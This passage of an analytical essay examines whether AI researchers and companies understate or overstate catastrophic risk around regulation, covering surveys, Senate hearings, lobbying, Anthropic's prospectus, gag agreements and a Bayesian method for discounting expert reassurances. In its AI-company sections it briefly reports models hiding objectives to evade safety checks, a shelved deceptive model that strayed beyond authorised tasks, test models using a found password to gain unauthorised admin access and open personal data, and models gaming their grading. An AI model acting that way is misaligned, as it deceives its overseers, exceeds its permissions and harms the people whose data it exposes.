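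Even the 5% median is higher than one would guess from how AI researchers usually talk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, calls researchers' tone on social media and in the press "wildly out of step" with an earlier survey, in which about half the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Researchers across the field might be saying less in public than they believe in private. A commenter suggested instead that some scientists distrust long speculative arguments and won't act on them even if they can't refute them. Such a person may write 10% on a form that requires a number and then not think about it again. Unlike virologists, who can estimate accident rates from past accidents, AI researchers have nothing similar to count.

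A smaller survey supports Krueger's idea that many researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the term for Russell's claim that machines with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. They may have been less worried because they didn't know the arguments, or they may not have read about the danger because they found it too implausible.

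Few surveys ask AI researchers about regulation directly. One that does, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), concerns a different issue, AI that might have experiences of its own. About 250 researchers and 370 members of the public rated each proposal from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement):

| Proposal | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 | 0.81 |
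| Governments should never pass any regulation | −1.17 | −0.99 |
| Developers should never build such systems | −0.70 | 0.20 |

The researchers were much less keen than the public on immediate rules or a permanent halt, either of which might restrict their work. But they rejected permanent freedom from regulation at least as firmly as the public did. People determined to prevent government regulation would not have rejected it, even anonymously.

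### Holding back a warning

Researchers who fear loss of control have their own reasons to speak mildly, including press coverage. Russell once told a private meeting that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots, as Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* recounts from his book *Human Compatible*. He had been willing to share an estimate with colleagues that he didn't want to give the public, at least not in that form.

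The book itself takes a gentler approach. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, admired how Russell had made the danger sound normal. Russell starts with familiar worries, such as surveillance, faked videos and biased algorithms, and presents superintelligence as a later stage of the same problem. Alexander thought that several of the present harms were exaggerated and that only a careful reader would notice Russell's qualifications. He saw why this was persuasive but felt uneasy about it. One reader replied that he should trust the unease, because audiences can combine the evidence that actually convinced a writer with what they already know, but can't do that with arguments chosen to sound respectable.

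Others have described deliberate restraint. In *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, wrote that too many people concerned about AI safety had told them the same thing. These people thought it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but they campaigned for something milder because they expected to lose credibility if they sounded extreme. Leahy and Alfour named nobody and were arguing for a halt themselves, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

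A researcher can honestly ask for a modest law. Someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% can say so publicly and still support a bill that would reduce it only a little, because no stronger bill could pass. The researcher softens the risk only if they tell legislators it is 5%, or talk about fraud and cyberattacks and leave out the 30%. A researcher who does this is playing down the danger to get regulation, which is the opposite of the motive critics usually suspect.

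Such restraint can also reinforce itself. Suppose ten researchers each believe the risk is 30% but say 10% because they expect anything higher to sound eccentric. A legislator who hears all ten will conclude that experts agree on 10%. An eleventh researcher who honestly says 30% will then look eccentric, and the others will feel they were right to be careful.

Nate Soares argued against this caution in a June 2025 essay, *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He thinks listeners take the danger less seriously when they notice that speakers are embarrassed by their own beliefs. He recalled a dinner at which he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material.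 The official described much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity.

One anecdote can't show how most politicians would react, and Soares was about to publish a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Blunt warnings can also draw criticism. NASA was accused of spreading panic after it warned of an Arctic ozone hole in 1992. But the guests at that dinner had misjudged their listener, and people who soften a warning for an audience seldom find out whether they needed to.

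Some senior researchers no longer hold back. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). According to the same report, Hinton said there that superintelligence is closer than expected and that people do not know how to control it. Christiano worries that training rewards systems for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His best-known work was on this kind of training, so he was drawing attention to a weakness in something he had helped develop, as Roy Curtiss did when he reported results that made his weakened bacteria look less safe.

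## AI companies: what they say when a law is pending, and the charge that they exaggerate

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. Many other leading researchers still work for firms that build the most capable systems, warn that such systems could be catastrophic, and lobby on the laws that would cover them. Paul Berg and Ron Fouchier depended mainly on grants, whereas an AI company has customers, investors and rivals. A frightening statement can help the company with some of them and hurt it with others.

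### Sam Altman's two hearings

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested licensing or registration for models above a certain capability level.

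Altman was less direct about the danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist also testifying, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" (The Hill), and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

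That answer left out extinction. Two weeks later, Altman joined the many researchers who signed the statement on extinction risk. He seems to have understated the danger to the senators, but fear of regulation can't be the reason, because he was asking for it. Perhaps he expected them to take him less seriously if he talked about human extinction.

Altman had changed his position on regulation by his next major hearing, on May 8, 2025. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach. One senator asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to a machine transcript from Coconote. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to help develop AI standards. The other three executives said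 yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

The two positions on licensing are partly compatible, since licensing a few very powerful models could be much less burdensome than the process the senator described. It is harder to see why someone who wanted a licensing agency in 2023 would think even federal standards unnecessary in 2025.

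Altman still expected powerful AI and still worried about it. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he described OpenAI's goal as a system that could tackle complex problems at a human level in many fields. In July 2025, he told a Federal Reserve conference that he feared people might misuse superintelligence, lose control of it, or let it take over by accident.

The audience had clearly changed. Axios (2025) reported that the mood in Congress had moved sharply towards little or no regulation, so in both years Altman was recommending roughly what many of the senators already favoured. His private view before OpenAI existed was closer to his 2023 position. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through a lawsuit, he wrote that the proposed laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation".

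### Lobbying in Brussels and the states

OpenAI was arguing for lighter rules in Europe before the first hearing. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper objecting to parts of the draft AI Act. *Time* published the paper in June 2023. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The Act would have placed much heavier duties on systems labelled high-risk. Altman testified to the Senate a week after two committees of the European Parliament backed a draft of the Act, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Eight days after testifying, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

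OpenAI could sincerely believe that GPT-3 is fairly harmless and its successors are dangerous. But in its paper, OpenAI described its own work in a way that placed it outside a restricted category, as EcoHealth did in its letter to NIH.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and let the state sue them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for regulation, and two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he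 opposes it." Someone who thinks the danger is grave could still make Kwon's objections. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and two months later Altman told Senator Maria Cantwell that federal standards weren't needed.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, took a more mixed position. In July 2024 it refused to support SB 1047 unless legislators made changes, including removing a new state agency and most powers to punish a company before harm had occurred. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, counts this as public opposition. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

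In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a weaker successor, SB 53, which became California's current law. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a European code of practice or agreed to federal testing. A critic argues in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic publicly presented itself as supporting strong oversight while lobbying against independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and whistleblower protections. Anthropic made some of these objections openly in its July letter.

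The companies disagreed most clearly in Illinois. OpenAI backed a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The shield would not cover harm that developers caused intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", Fortune (2026) reported. In July Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, modelled on the laws in California and New York. When he signed it, Governor JB Pritzker accused many national politicians of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

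### A risk statement with liability attached

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Buyers can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important or omits a fact that the company had to disclose. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This makes a prospectus very different from statements that carry no penalty for being misleading. But the penalty mostly applies to understating risks. Buyers who paid too little because a company exaggerated its risks have lost nothing, so its lawyers add warnings freely.

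Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length isn't good evidence of alarm, because the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing firm, ran to 50,400 words. But Mills also notes that no other company in modern history had warned investors about threats to humanity.

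Anthropic's statements about catastrophe differ according to where it makes them:

| Setting | What Anthropic or its chief executive stated | Penalty for misleading people |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's public estimate | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | Usually none |
| The 2026 prospectus | Its own staff and others have raised concerns that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers lack proper safeguards | Buyers of shares can sue |
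| The company's report on its own models | The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is "low", up from "very low" | California can fine the company |

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) contains Amodei's figure. The rating comes from a news item on Webull, a share-trading service, about one of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk from its systems. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited large developers from making materially misleading statements about such risks, which effectively outlaws some softening.

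The three statements are consistent. Amodei's estimate covers everything that anyone might build, while the rating covers only the models Anthropic already has. The company might therefore seem calm to someone who read only the rating and alarmed to someone who read only the estimate.

The sentence in the prospectus, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length, is milder than Amodei's own words. It gives no probability and attributes the concern to unnamed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound normal. That is plausible, because a company selling shares wants to reassure buyers. A sceptic could answer that Amodei exaggerates in speeches and that his lawyers were more accurate. The wording doesn't show who is right, since investors already knew Amodei's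 estimate and Anthropic may have had no duty to repeat it.

Anthropic also described the same danger differently to each audience. In September, Amodei warned the public that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to anyone else. The law doesn't require it to, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

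Anthropic's more specific admissions are better evidence of what it believes. It told investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might therefore decline. It conceded that people had already got around its safeguards, and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A company that was sure its products were safe would not have needed to write any of this, and one that only wanted to sound powerful would have had reason to leave out the problems with alignment and safeguards.

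Despite the warning, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day. These sales don't show that investors disbelieved the warning, because a catastrophe that destroyed every company would make all shares equally worthless, and even an investor who expected one would have no reason to buy a different share. A warning of extinction may therefore deter investors less than a warning about one lost customer.

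### What companies let their staff say

Researchers at an AI company may stay silent because of their contracts. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo left without signing and said this put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk.

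Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision. *Vox* then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar terms and said the company would not enforce them.

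Such an agreement filters what the public hears even if nobody softens a statement. Someone who thinks a laboratory is reckless has to keep quiet or give up money, while someone who thinks it is careful can praise it freely. Outsiders had no way to know about this filtering until *Vox*'s report.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to abandon agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and promise not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the dangers they feared came from conduct that was still legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI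 agreed that debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline.

California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on serious safety incidents at large AI developers from being punished for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It doesn't give the same protection to employees who tell a newspaper, so it does more to protect reports to officials than public statements about risk. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a wider whistleblower bill in Congress in 2025.

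Managers can also decide what to publish. In December 2025, *Wired* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Kwon answered in a memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it also releases AI, it should build solutions as well as publish research. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work. Nobody has published the withheld findings, so outsiders can't tell how bad they were. If the accounts are accurate, the company softened its public account of the risks by leaving out research, whatever each economist believes.

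An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of extinction at more than 10% (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). According to Lansing, Amodei publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Lansing suspects that he had little choice, because the company was about to disclose the same dangers to the SEC. Before the prospectus came out, the industry site The State of AI wrote that if Anthropic played down the danger, one of its own research leaders would be on record contradicting it. Letting employees speak freely can therefore make a company's own statements more honest.

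### The charge that companies exaggerate

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun make the opposite accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the risks. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone may download and adapt. The same month LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture the industry's regulators. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. At the time LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and had much to lose from limits on doing so, so he also had an interest in the conclusion he reached.

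Other critics think the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end civilisation also sounds capable enough to be useful to a business. People made the same complaint in 2019, when OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company released the full model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

Newport, a computer scientist, also thinks the companies overstate the danger, but doesn't accuse them of insincerity. He suspects that Altman, Amodei and many of their staff hold a quasi-religious belief that they are building something that will save or destroy the world. If so, their wish to see their own work as enormously important would be leading them to exaggerate the risk.

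The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Laws the company should support | Its warnings should |
|---|---|---|
| It softens the danger to avoid regulation | Voluntary standards, protection from lawsuits, weak federal rules that override state laws | Become milder as a vote approaches |
| It exaggerates to shut out rivals | Licences and other costs that small firms and open-source developers must also bear | Become louder as a vote approaches |
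| It exaggerates to advertise | None that would cost it much | Dwell on how capable its products are |
| It is sincerely worried | Some rules that restrict its own work | Stay much the same for every audience |

The theory about shutting out rivals fits Altman's licensing proposal, though he said at the same hearing that rules should not burden small companies with requirements only large ones could handle. It doesn't fit the laws that followed very well. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. A large firm trying to shut out start-ups would therefore want them to bear the same costs, but SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heavier duties for large firms.

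Ng and LeCun's version of the charge fits the evidence better if the rivals are large companies. SB 1047 would have applied to Meta's biggest open models, and Anthropic came close to supporting it. Anthropic was already publishing safety plans, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a competitor that had none. But OpenAI, which LeCun also accused, opposed SB 1047, the bill that best fits the theory.

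OpenAI's positions match the first row of the table more closely. It sought a lighter regulatory category in Europe, opposed SB 1047, asked for relief from state laws and backed the liability shield in Illinois. Its warnings don't match as well. Altman played down the danger in 2023, when he wanted regulation, and described it vividly in July 2025, when he didn't. His case suggests companies can resist a law without playing down the danger, because they can argue instead about China, innovation or which government should be in charge.

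### The federal proposals of 2026

Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 is harder to explain. A fairly strong House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was pending in Congress. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

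In October, *Politico* revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft of its own AI safety bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators who inspected them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, officials would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to their judgement and would have to consider how the block might harm the developer. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.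 Hashim considers its rules on security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Someone who thinks AI might be able to take over the internet within a year would presumably want the government to be able to act faster than this. So the draft is evidence against the simple explanation that Anthropic's warnings reflect sincere concern. It is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates to win strict rules, because the rules it asked for were loose.

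Anthropic had another reason to want a judge involved. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a security risk. In August a district court ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September an appeals panel upheld the label. A company treated this way might fear arbitrary enforcement and still believe everything it says about the danger. A company spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

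Samin, an activist, alleges that Anthropic's representatives say much less about extinction to officials than to the public. If he is right, the company softens its risk statements for the people who write the laws. He offers no record of such a meeting, but legislators who attended one could confirm or deny his allegation.

Britain does not yet have an AI bill for companies to support or oppose. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and he has indicated that such principles should come before British legislation. Companies can endorse a principle like that while giving up almost nothing, so their first reactions will reveal little.

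### Disclosures that cost the company something

A company's statement is more credible when making it hurts its business. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

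The delay lost OpenAI sales and gave its rivals some time. The advertising theory predicts boasts about dangerous abilities, but few customers want an assistant that deceives them. However, OpenAI limited its losses by releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may also have gained a reputation for caution, and releasing a deceptive model could have hurt it more than the delay did.

Anthropic likewise disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Mills reports that in one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals of their own, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

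Anthropic also told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors. The company has an interest in making this complaint, but if it is accurate, companies that disclose less face less scrutiny, which gives rivals a good reason not to disclose their own incidents.

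## How much to discount an expert's risk statement

When an expert tells legislators that an experiment or an AI model is safe, they seldom have the leaked emails and drafts that historians use. They know what the expert said and that the expert would probably rather avoid a new law. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much the statement should still change their estimate of the risk.

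### The arithmetic of a reassurance

Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a hazard is serious, and asks an honest but fallible expert, who will either reassure the official or warn them. The expert reassures with probability 0.9 if the hazard is minor and 0.2 if it is serious.

In 1,000 such cases, 300 hazards would be serious and 700 minor. The expert would reassure the official about 60 of the serious ones (300 × 0.2) and 630 of the minor ones (700 × 0.9). After a reassurance, the chance that the hazard is serious is therefore

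60 / (60 + 630) ≈ 0.09

The expert would warn about 240 serious hazards and 70 minor ones, so after a warning the chance is

240 / (240 + 70) ≈ 0.77

Now suppose fear of regulation leads half of the experts who would have warned to reassure instead. The probability of a reassurance rises to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if the hazard is serious, and to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 if it is minor. The official would hear reassurances about 180 serious hazards and 665 minor ones:

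180 / (180 + 665) ≈ 0.21

Experts would still warn about 120 serious hazards and 35 minor ones, and 120 / (120 + 35) is again about 0.77.

Softening weakens only the reassurance because it lowers the reassurance's likelihood ratio and leaves the warning's unchanged. This ratio is how many times more probable a statement is if the hazard is serious than if it is minor, or the reverse. An honest reassurance is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as probable if the hazard is minor, but with softening the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. A warning remains eight times as probable if the hazard is serious, because softening removes half of the true warnings and half of the false ones, reducing their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.05.

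A biased reassurance is still weak evidence of safety. Even if every worried expert softened, a reassurance would leave the chance that the hazard is serious at its starting value of 0.3. It would raise that chance only if experts were more likely to reassure people about serious hazards than about minor ones, as might happen if a company ran a safety campaign only after finding a problem.

Whether the discount matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the hazard is serious. It is worth buying if the chance of a serious hazard is above 0.15. If the expert's estimate is below 0.15 but the estimate adjusted for softening is above it, an official who takes the expert's estimate at face value would refuse the precaution, while one who adjusts it would buy. If the precaution cost $5 million, both would buy it as long as the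 expert's estimate was above 0.05.

The figure of one half is invented. No one can estimate a real one from the documented cases, because people mostly looked for softening where they already suspected it.

### When a warning becomes stronger or weaker evidence

Softening can remove different shares of the true and false warnings. If a share *a* of the true warnings and a share *b* of the false ones remain, the likelihood ratio of a warning is 8 × *a* / *b*. Experts may hold back mainly the warnings they feel least sure of, which are more often false. If 60% of the true warnings remain but only 20% of the false ones, the ratio rises to 24, and a warning raises the chance to 0.91. The effect is similar in the cheap-talk model, where the scientist calls a risk "high" only above a raised cutoff.

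Experts may also soften true warnings more often than false ones, because serious hazards are more likely to lead to a law and the experts who find them may have the most to fear. If only 25% of true warnings survive softening but 75% of false ones do, a warning raises the chance that the hazard is real to just 0.53.

When experts exaggerate risks for attention or advantage, their warnings become weaker evidence, just as softening weakens reassurances. Suppose half of the experts who would have reassured the official give a warning instead. The probability of a warning becomes 0.9 if the hazard is serious and 0.55 if it is minor, so a warning raises the chance that the hazard is serious to only 0.41. A reassurance is still as strong evidence as before, because no expert in this example has a motive to give a false one.

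| What experts do | Chance the hazard is serious after a reassurance | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Soften half of all warnings | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Soften 40% of true warnings and 80% of false ones | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Soften 75% of true warnings and 25% of false ones | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Turn half of all reassurances into warnings | 0.09 | 0.41 |

An official therefore needs to know whether an expert speaking to a particular audience is likely to overstate or understate the risk. AI companies are the hardest case, since critics accuse them of both. If half of the experts who thought a hazard was serious reassured people, and half of those who thought it was minor warned them, then warnings and reassurances would be equally common whatever the hazard, and the official would learn nothing from either.

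Worried experts may also say nothing, as Edward Holmes and Kristian Andersen did about the Global Virome Project. If half of the experts who would otherwise warn the public kept quiet, and nobody else did, silence would be as alarming as a warning. But experts also stay silent because they are busy or dislike publicity. If half of all experts would have said nothing anyway, silence raises the chance only from 0.3 to 0.36.

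### Ten signatures on one letter

A letter from ten experts would be much stronger evidence than a statement from one if all ten were honest and reached their views independently. The likelihood ratios would then multiply. Ten reassurances would be 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million, times as probable if the hazard were minor as if it were serious, and the chance that it was serious would fall to about 1 in 8 million.

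Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared interest would make all ten experts sign regardless of what they believed. If the hazard is serious, the probability that all ten sign is about 0.5, since ten honest experts would almost never all make the same mistake. If it is minor, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.67. The letter therefore lowers the chance that the hazard is serious only to 0.24, while a single expert with the same 50% chance of signing regardless would lower it to 0.21. The letter is slightly weaker evidence because ten honest experts would all agree that a minor hazard is minor only about a third of the time, which makes unanimity a little suspicious.

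The organiser can also choose whom to ask. In a field of 100 honest experts, about 20 would mistakenly think a serious hazard was minor, so an organiser could almost certainly find ten to sign. Readers need to know how many people refused, which readers of the letter in *The Lancet* didn't. The number is known for one of the 1977 Gordon Conference protests. Knowing it can rule out that the signers were a hand-picked minority, but not that they shared an interest.

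Experts can depend on each other without sharing any interest. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. For *J* experts whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the answer is

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ten experts and a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the effective number of independent experts is n = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more experts barely raises n, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.67.

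In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collect measured correlations between experts' forecasts. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Forecasts also agree when they are all correct, so putting these correlations straight into the formula probably exaggerates the problem. Broomell and Budescu trace much of the agreement to experts using the same information, especially when the pieces of information are closely related. They also cite Robin Hogarth's result that a new adviser who differs from the others can be worth more than a more accurate one who doesn't.

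The formula may give too much weight to statements from a research field facing regulation, because it treats the errors as random. A shared wish to avoid a law would bias everyone's estimate in the same direction, and adding more signatures would not average out that bias.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) identified when a second opinion adds evidence. Suppose a virologist drafts a reassuring letter, and a colleague signs 80% of such letters whether or not they are correct. The colleague's signature leaves the likelihood ratio at 4.5 (4.5 × 0.8 / 0.8). If the colleague checks the evidence first and signs 80% of the correct letters but only 40% of the mistaken ones, the ratio doubles to 9, and the chance that the hazard is serious falls from 0.09 to about 0.05. The colleague doesn't need to do a separate experiment, as long as the check could have led to a refusal.

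### Checks a listener can make

The easiest check is to ask exactly what the expert denies, because it requires only the statement. Suppose the 0.3 chance of a serious hazard consists of a 0.1 chance that a bacterium could start an epidemic and a 0.2 chance that it could cause some other serious harm. If an expert who is certain to be right says it can't start an epidemic, the chance of serious harm is still 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The reassurance that Congress received about *E. coli* K-12 in 1977 had this weakness.

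A narrow denial isn't always evasive and may be the more honest choice, as it was in the title of Shan-Lu Liu's 2020 commentary. It also helps to compare what an expert denies with what they assert elsewhere. *Science versus Spin* points out that some scientists in the bird flu dispute argued that accidents mattered little because H5N1 wasn't especially dangerous, but also that journals had to publish the research because it could help avert a horrific pandemic.

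When experts become less worried about a risk, a listener can ask what new data came with the change. An experiment that others can repeat is evidence whatever the motives of the person who ran it. A lack of new data is a reason for doubt, as with the later changes to Berg's draft retraction. But experts can also have good reasons to reinterpret old data, and a field's own safety rules can prevent the experiments that would produce new data, as happened with tumour virus DNA. Even when there is new data, researchers who want to reassure people may have chosen tests they expected to pass.

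The listener should then ask who gains. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias is the obvious explanation, though companies may also pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising. Because interests are fairly easy to discover, it is tempting to rely on them too much. The people who know most about a new technology nearly always have a stake in it, and so do many of their critics. An expert's statement deserves extra weight when it goes against the expert's own interest, as Roy Curtiss's did about weakened bacteria, but a company can also accept a small loss to gain a reputation for candour.

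People outside the field are another source. The infectious-disease specialists at Falmouth in 1977 were especially useful because several had tested K-12 themselves. Outsiders who have only read the insiders' summary add much less because they haven't checked the evidence. Outsiders may also compete with the field for money, or lack the practical knowledge to see that a feared accident could never happen.

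Finally, a listener can look for statements made under oath, under threat of a lawsuit, or anonymously. A penalty for lying works best on statements of fact, because it is much harder to prove that someone lied about finding a theory "plausible", the word at issue in Andersen's testimony to Congress. The penalty may also apply mainly to understating risk, as with a company prospectus. Anonymity, as in the nanotechnology surveys, removes only some of the reasons to soften a statement.

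Private messages can mislead too. In 2009 someone published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In one, a scientist mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and many readers took this as a confession that temperatures were falling. The decline was in tree-ring measurements that stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. British inquiries found no dishonesty, although one concluded that a published graph was misleading because the scientists hadn't explained how they combined the data.

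### Can a novice choose between experts?

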